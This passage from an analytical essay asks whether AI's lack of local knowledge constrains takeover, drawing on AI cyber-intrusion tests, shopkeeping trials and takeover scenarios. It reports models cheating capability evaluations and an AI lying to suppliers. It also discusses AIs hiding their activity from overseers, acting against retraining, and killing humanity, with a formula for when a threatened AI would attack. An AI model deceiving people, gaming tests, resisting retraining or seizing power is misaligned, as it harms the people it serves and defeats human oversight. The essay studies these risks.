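Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to what it detected. Help Net Security lists other differences from a real company. The network was small and had no real users, AISI had turned off one standard protection for technical reasons, and a setup mistake let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating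 the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided.

The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a separate score for tasks that involve evading detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. If skill at hiding is improving more slowly than skill at breaking in, tests without defenders will increasingly overstate what an AI could do against a defender who is watching. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that such tests include active defenders as well as passive, vulnerable targets.

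The scores may be too high or too low for other reasons. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that exploits a flaw in the test may look more capable than it is. But AISI also limits how much computing each attempt can use, and it expects models would do better with more.

### Running a shop

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the trial, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in realistic jobs. The AI chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

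Anthropic's account shows why. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for about $15 online, but the AI said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost because it quoted prices without checking. It told some customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Employees repeatedly talked it into giving discounts, and it resumed them within days of announcing that it would stop.

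The AI also sold cans of Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get them free. That the cans were free there is an example of Hayek's knowledge of time and place, since no database of soft drink prices would include it. A customer told the AI about the fridge, so it had this local knowledge, but it carried on as before.

Some of the discounts are harder to classify. An experienced shopkeeper would have known which customers were joking or trying their luck, which is partly local knowledge. But the AI knew that nearly all its customers worked for Anthropic, and it still offered a special discount to Anthropic employees.

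Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. With newer models and better records of stock and customers, most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic partly credited procedures such as making the AI check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The AI was still easy to fool. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

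Andon Labs has also tested shopkeeping in simulation. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave models a vending machine to run and $500, and charged them $2 a day. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one human who tried the task finished with $844. But in its worst run, the model ended with less than it started with. Models misread delivery dates, looked for goods that had not arrived and then turned to unrelated things. One treated the business as closed and, when the daily fee continued, tried to report a crime to the FBI.

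The models seem to have broken down because they could not recover from a small mistake. A model can keep only a limited amount of text in view, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between the breakdowns and the point at which that space filled up.

A harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, roughly eight times what Claude earned. Claude also lied to suppliers and promised refunds that it never paid. This may be profitable in a one-year simulation, but a real shop that did it would probably lose its customers.

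In spring 2026, Andon Labs let an AI open a real shop in San Francisco and hire people to staff it. Employees can tell a manager what they see on the shop floor, so an AI that employs people may not need to gather as much local knowledge itself, as long as it listens to them.

### Paid remote work

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, covers a much wider range of work. Its designers collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. On average, a project had taken a professional about 29 hours and cost about $630. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best system, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240.

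Evaluators rejected much of the work as poor quality. Other submissions were incomplete, such as a video that was far too short, or had files that would not open. Lack of local knowledge again explains little of this failure, because each project came with a brief and the files the freelancer had used. The figure also comes from models of October 2025, and the speed of progress on AISI's networks suggests that it is a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

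### Why the comparison is weak

The shop and freelance results come from older models than the Zero Energy results, so a year of progress may explain some of the gap. Even for the same model, nobody has matched the tasks for difficulty. The Last Ones and the average freelance project seem close in length, at about 20 and 29 hours of human work. But an intruder usually knows at once whether a step has worked, while an animator can finish a film without knowing whether the client will like it. AI tends to improve faster at tasks where a computer can check the answer, so it might be better at hacking than at animation even if both required the same amount of local knowledge.

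An intrusion also ends when it succeeds, whereas in *Vending-Bench 2* the AI must keep making sensible decisions for a simulated year, and an early mistake can harm its results in the months that follow.

Neither activity is close to what a takeover would involve. A company that loses its network can often restore it, as Maersk did, and its customers can go elsewhere in the meantime. Breaking into ten thousand networks would be far more serious, but the harm to a society would still depend on how far people could repair the networks or find substitutes, and no test network includes either response.

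The AI that sold Coke Zero could rely on markets to supply the cans, so even an AI that ran a shop perfectly would not have shown that it could plan an economy, as Hayek's planner must. An AI's failure as a shopkeeper doesn't show that it could not rule either, since a ruler can leave the shops to shopkeepers and tax them. These trials also don't test the work on machines and supply chains that forecasts of self-sufficient AI are about.

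### A fairer test

A better test would have the same AI disrupt a system and then run it. Researchers could simulate a town with a power station, a waterworks, a hospital and forty firms. Some facts about the town would be in its records, and only simulated managers and repair crews, who might forget things or lie, would know the others. The AI would first have to stop the water supply for a week while defenders tried to restore it. It would then take charge of the town in the condition it had left it, and would have to keep water and power above an agreed level through a simulated year of storms, breakdowns and late deliveries.

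Human teams could be used to match the difficulty. The designers would give them all the information and adjust the two tasks until people succeeded at each about equally often. Then they would test the AI with and without the local information. The asymmetry predicts results something like these invented ones:

| Task | Success without local information | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the water supply | 70% | 80% |
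| Running the town for a year | 10% | 65% |

Here the information raises the success rate by 10 percentage points for disruption and 55 for running the town. The difference between those gains is the important result. If the success rate for running the town rose only from 10% to 15%, the AI's main problem would be poor judgement or an inability to stick to a plan, as it seems to have been in the office shop. If both success rates rose by 50 points, disruption would need local knowledge about as much as running the town does, at least in that town.

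Some runs of the second task should start with an undamaged town, because otherwise a low score might reflect the damage and not the difficulty of running the town. In half of the runs, the designers could also tell the AI about the second task in advance. An AI that knew it would have to run the town afterwards would presumably try to break less, and would need to know more about what depended on the waterworks.

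The main weakness of such a test is that a simulated town contains only the facts its designers thought to include. Hayek's argument is largely about facts that nobody has collected, so a simulation would probably make running the town look too easy. The designers could reduce this problem by using fault records from a real waterworks and asking its staff to play themselves, but they would still miss anything the staff don't think to mention until a pump fails.

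## Which takeover scenarios does the knowledge problem constrain?

In the simulated town, the AI has to run a place it has just disrupted. In some takeovers it would have very little to run, because humans would keep doing the work or because the AI did not care about surviving. How much Hayek's knowledge problem limits a takeover therefore depends on what the AI would have to run afterwards.

| Scenario | Local knowledge the AI needs | When it needs it | What its lack does |
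|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction by a system indifferent to its own survival | Where people are, if it is to kill all of them | During the attack | May prevent extinction, but doesn't affect mass killing |
| Disabling only rivals or their computers | Where the rivals' machines and backups are, and what else depends on them | Before the attack, and for as long as the rivals could rebuild | Delays the takeover or makes it temporary |
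| Ruling by threat while humans run the economy | Whom to threaten, what they fear and who could hit back | Before and after | Can prevent the takeover, though ignorance of production doesn't affect it |
| Replacing human officials and planning the economy | Nearly everything Hayek's planner would need | Every day afterwards | Prevents a sudden change and delays a step-by-step one |
| Killing humans and continuing alone | Where people are, and how to keep power stations, chip factories and robots working | During the attack, then afterwards | Doesn't affect mass killing, but may deter the AI or make it wait |
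| Gradual handover, in which AI already does the work | What each job requires | Before each job changes hands | Delays the takeover |

Hayek's argument applies in full only to planning the economy, and least to a system that doesn't care whether it survives. Such a system needs no goals of its own because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, human misuse may begin with an AI working exactly as intended. A person who wanted to kill as many people as possible would not be put off by having nobody left to repair the data centres. In 2023 somebody told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It did little more than search the web and post on Twitter, but it lacked the ability to do harm rather than an understanding of supply chains.

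If such an attack left survivors and the AI then stopped running, the result would be a disaster but not necessarily a takeover, because the survivors might still rebuild and decide their own future.

### Leaving the economy to humans

An AI that disables its rivals or rules by threat can leave the economy to the people who already run it. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, described how this might begin. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argued that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if they worked together, by which he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumed that somebody would build an AI as capable as a person working remotely by about 2036, a date he considered fairly soon. Training it would take 10³⁰ calculations and running it would take 10¹⁴ a second, so the computing power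 used for training could afterwards run the AI for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each, more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves.

Humans could attack or switch off the few places that held most of the copies' servers. Karnofsky therefore thought the copies would need one or more "AI headquarters", where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies might buy or rent the property for them, so that it officially belonged to people. Or the AIs might stay on a company's own servers and fake the evidence of what they were doing. Once a headquarters had enough weapons, governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

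AIs in this position could buy what they needed without knowing how anyone made it. They would need to know which people would help without reporting them and how much the authorities suspected, much as a coup plotter does. But small countries can often deter an invasion and still can't make the rest of the world obey them. To control humanity's future, the AIs would have to threaten far more than the people who came near their headquarters, or disarm everyone else.

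Karnofsky suggests, among other scenarios, that the AIs could infiltrate computers so thoroughly that they could "disable or control most others' equipment". They would presumably want to spare the power stations and chip makers they relied on, so they would have to know what else depended on each machine they switched off. They would also have to find every backup, because a rival developer could restore an AI from one disconnected drive, much as Maersk rebuilt its network. The AIs would have to keep looking for such copies, or for new rivals, long after the attack.

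An AI that people depended on might be able to threaten them without weapons. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can have the legal authority and the physical means to switch off an AI, yet hesitate because it has no other way to run its payments or deliveries. The humans' ignorance then matters more than the AI's. If Ukraine's engineers had forgotten how to operate substations by hand in 2015, whoever controlled the software would have had much more power over them. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend keeping independent fallback systems and human expertise.

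So ignorance of the economy would not prevent either kind of takeover. It would limit what the AI could extract, as it does for the taxing AI in Thompson's model, and leave the AI dependent on people who might rebel.

### A robot economy before the killing

An AI that wants to get rid of that dependence can learn to run things before it turns on anyone. This happens in one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. By the end of 2027, a misaligned AI called Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup in the United States, but it doesn't try because people could probably still switch it off. Instead, it gives officials excellent advice, and they come to consult it for hours every day. Within a few months, it knows everything important that happens in its own company and in the American government.

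In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones in which AI acts as the central planner. Agent-5 directs human workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses, including in the details of building each factory. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs merge into a single successor, and most people either pretend to do their old jobs or live comfortably on a state income. In mid-2030, once humans begin to obstruct its expansion, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and drones hunt down the few survivors.

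The AI Impacts argument about maintenance largely doesn't apply to this order of events, because by 2030 the AI has been running factories for two years, with permission and investors' money.

The planning in the story is also easier than the planning Hayek had in mind. The zones trade with the ordinary economy around them, so the AI can buy parts it can't make and see what they cost. New factories built to the AI's own designs should be more predictable than old ones. And a planner that mainly produces more robots and factories doesn't have to guess what millions of households want to buy.

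But the story still assumes that a planner can get all this right very quickly. *AI 2027* estimates that the zones could double their output in about a year without outside trade, and supports this by noting that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. That is weak evidence, because a car factory assembles parts that many other factories make. Doubling the whole economy would also require doubling the steelworks, the chip plants and all their suppliers.

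Suppose the robot economy starts at 1% of the size of the human one, which stays the same size. If the robot economy doubles every D years, it catches up after

D × log₂(100) years,

which is about 6.6 years if it doubles every year. If missing parts and unforeseen breakdowns stretch the doubling time to two years, catching up takes about 13 years. Local knowledge that the AI lacked would in that case put off the killing by several years. It would prevent the killing only if the AI's mistakes stopped the robot economy from growing at all, or if people used the extra time to regain control.

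### Handing over the work

Control could also pass to AI without anyone plotting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which companies and governments give more and more work to AI because it does it better or more cheaply, and those that refuse lose out to those that don't.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people both because people can steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to do the work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of national income, so a government or company that ruined its people would soon ruin itself. If AI did the work, that protection would weaken. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to please its citizens, as is already true of some governments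 with large oil revenues.

They distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people remain well off but have less and less say in what happens, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Hayek's argument doesn't constrain this scenario because nobody has to plan the economy. Companies run by AI could buy and sell as companies do now, and a rise in the price of tin would lead them to use less of it. Each AI would need to know only its own job. An employer who gave an AI work it didn't understand would lose money, so an AI would usually need to understand a job before taking it over.

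Lee may be right that no single AI will be able to take over, but humans could still lose control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any one AI winning, and they would expect it to happen in a world of many competing AIs.

People who knew things an AI could not easily learn would keep their jobs longer, but they could seem indispensable for years and then lose those jobs quickly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how firms combine people and machines, finds that under certain conditions, the human share of the work falls smoothly as AI improves when people and AI work in the same firms. But if the economy has already split into firms run only by machines and firms staffed only by people, a small improvement in AI can put all the human firms out of business at once.

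*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams let the assistant's output replace their own values, and the teams still do better in the market, important work could drift away from what humans want even though humans are nominally still doing it.

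The most obvious objection is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that speeds up the loss of control but none that slows it down. He argues that societies react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when customers who believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. So the prospect of very powerful AI could set off serious conflict before such AI exists, and that conflict could change the course of events.

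This is a fair criticism, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not coordinate to stop the process. They answer that companies which profit from AI will spend some of the profit on influencing politics and public opinion, and cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign as a precedent. That example can support either side, since many governments eventually restricted smoking. Jedlička shows that a forecast should allow for resistance, but not that resistance would succeed.

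Strikes would also lose their force as AI learned what the strikers knew, though people could still vote and protest.

### Learning on the job

An AI could also gain the missing knowledge for the more violent scenarios through ordinary business. After years of running a waterworks for a paying customer, it would know which pumps failed in cold weather, without having stolen anything or asked suspicious questions. Karnofsky expected companies to put AI to work throughout the economy because it was profitable. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that AI systems will eventually be in a position to disempower humanity unless people deliberately change how they deploy them.

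The economics of the firm also supports this view. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that AI will lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. They also warn that people may invest less in their own skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect this underinvestment wherever a task looks likely to be automated, because there is little point in training ten years for a job that may soon disappear. The people best able to run things without AI could therefore become scarce even before AI had replaced them.

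But the knowledge AIs gained at work would be scattered among many customers' systems. The AI at the waterworks and the AI at the chip factory might come from rival developers, and even copies of one AI might not have permission to share what they learned. A takeover that relied on pooling all this knowledge would face something like Hayek's problem again.

The copies might not have to pool their local knowledge. Hayek's answer to scattered knowledge was to leave decisions to the people on the spot, and cooperating AIs could do the same. The copy at the waterworks could keep the pumps running without explaining them to a central planner, provided it shared the other copies' goals and had some way, such as prices, to find out what they needed. For an AI that wanted to continue alone, this would be the most complete way to avoid the knowledge problem. But it depends on thousands of copies keeping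 the same goals while doing different work under human supervision, and nobody has shown that they would.

### An AI that misjudges what it knows

An AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would eventually shut down because it didn't know how to make chips, but that would not save anybody. If an AI needs certain knowledge only after it attacks, lacking that knowledge protects people only if the AI cares what happens afterwards and foresees the problem.

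*Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World?* (2023) responds to people who say that AI can't take over because it depends on humans for electricity and chips. The post, by an investor who blogs about AI, imagines an AI like a child with an IQ of 200 and access to unusual resources. It would be good at tasks that gave it quick feedback, such as influencing public opinion, but poor at judging plans it couldn't test, such as plans for fighting a war. If several leading AIs differed in how well they judged their own abilities, one that wrongly believed it could take over might act before any that really could. The attempt could lead to anything from a useful warning to a lifeless Earth, and the AI might win and then die because it couldn't maintain its own technology. The author guesses that something like this has more than a 10% chance of happening if AI progress stays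 fairly steady and no single AI is far ahead.

Experiments find that AI systems overrate themselves. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI agents estimated the chance that they had succeeded at tasks they had just finished. One of Google's Gemini models estimated 77% on average but had succeeded only 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about which tasks it could do. All of them stayed overconfident after repeated failures, though some, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, became much less so. These then made far fewer risky decisions, because the models tended to avoid risks they recognized.

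Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, though the 2025 study found no clear tendency for more capable models to judge themselves more accurately. The tests also differ greatly from a takeover, in which an AI could not fail a few times and adjust its estimate.

A comment under the 2023 post doubts that an AI could be clever enough to attempt a takeover and still so wrong about its chances. It argues that training should weed out AIs that judge badly, for instance because they lose money when they trade shares. It adds that much depends on whether there are five such AIs or 500. Suppose each AI has a 2% chance of badly overrating itself. The chance that at least one of n does so is

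1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is about 10% for five AIs, 64% for 50 and almost 100% for 500. This assumes independent errors, so 500 copies of the same model would count as something closer to one AI.

An AI might also act too early without being mistaken. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that developers may retrain an AI or replace it with a newer model. For the AI, retraining that gave it different goals would be as bad as defeat. The post suggests that such an AI would weigh how fast it was losing its goals against how fast its chances of success were improving.

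This is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose the AI's chance of taking over and then surviving alone rises by g each year, and that it faces a steady risk h per year of losing its goals or its opportunity. If its present chance is P, waiting another year gains it about g and costs it about h × P. So it waits until

P = g/h.

If g is five percentage points and h is 20% a year, the AI acts when its chance reaches 25%. If h is only 10%, it waits until its chance reaches 50%. A harder knowledge problem would make the AI's chances improve more slowly, and under this formula it would then act at worse odds. With g at two percentage points and h at 20%, it would act at a 10% chance, because it would gain so little by waiting. Not knowing how to run an industrial economy would make a threatened AI less likely to survive its own attack, but it could also lead the AI to attack sooner.

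### Would an AI with long-term goals choose these scenarios?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still find the sorting reassuring. People usually expect an AI to seize power because power helps with almost any long-term goal. But an AI with long-term goals also has good reason to care about what happens afterwards. Destroying everything would end its own plans. Ruling by threat, or disabling only its rivals, would leave it relying on people who had good reason to sabotage it. So such an AI seems to have least reason to choose the scenarios it could carry out without understanding the economy, and the scenarios it would prefer require knowledge that it may not have for a long time. Even the AI in *AI 2027* waits "unusually long (by human standards)" before it kills anyone.

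The AI would also have options other than takeover. A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* remarks that people rarely contemplate taking over the world, and that an AI weaker than everyone else combined would probably look for other ways to get what it wanted, including openly admitting that its goals differed from other people's. The formula above leaves out these options because it counts the AI's gain as zero unless the AI attacks. If peaceful trade would get the AI 30% of what it could gain by ruling, a takeover attempt with a 25% chance of success would not be worth making. The post's author agreed that takeover is much less attractive to an AI that isn't likely to succeed.

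*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* makes a similar case from history, arguing that species and human groups with conflicting goals have often settled into arrangements that were not catastrophic. They have, but such arrangements are easier to keep while each side would struggle to do without the other. An AI that learned to maintain itself would no longer depend on humans in this way.

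The sceptic's reply is strong against stories in which a far-sighted AI kills everyone as soon as it can. It doesn't cover people who use an AI to destroy, or an AI that is mistaken or about to lose its chance to act. It is weaker against rule by threat than it looks, because a patient AI could depend on the people it ruled for a while if it expected to learn from them and replace them later. It doesn't apply to gradual handover, which could happen without any AI choosing it if enough employers found AI cheaper than people.
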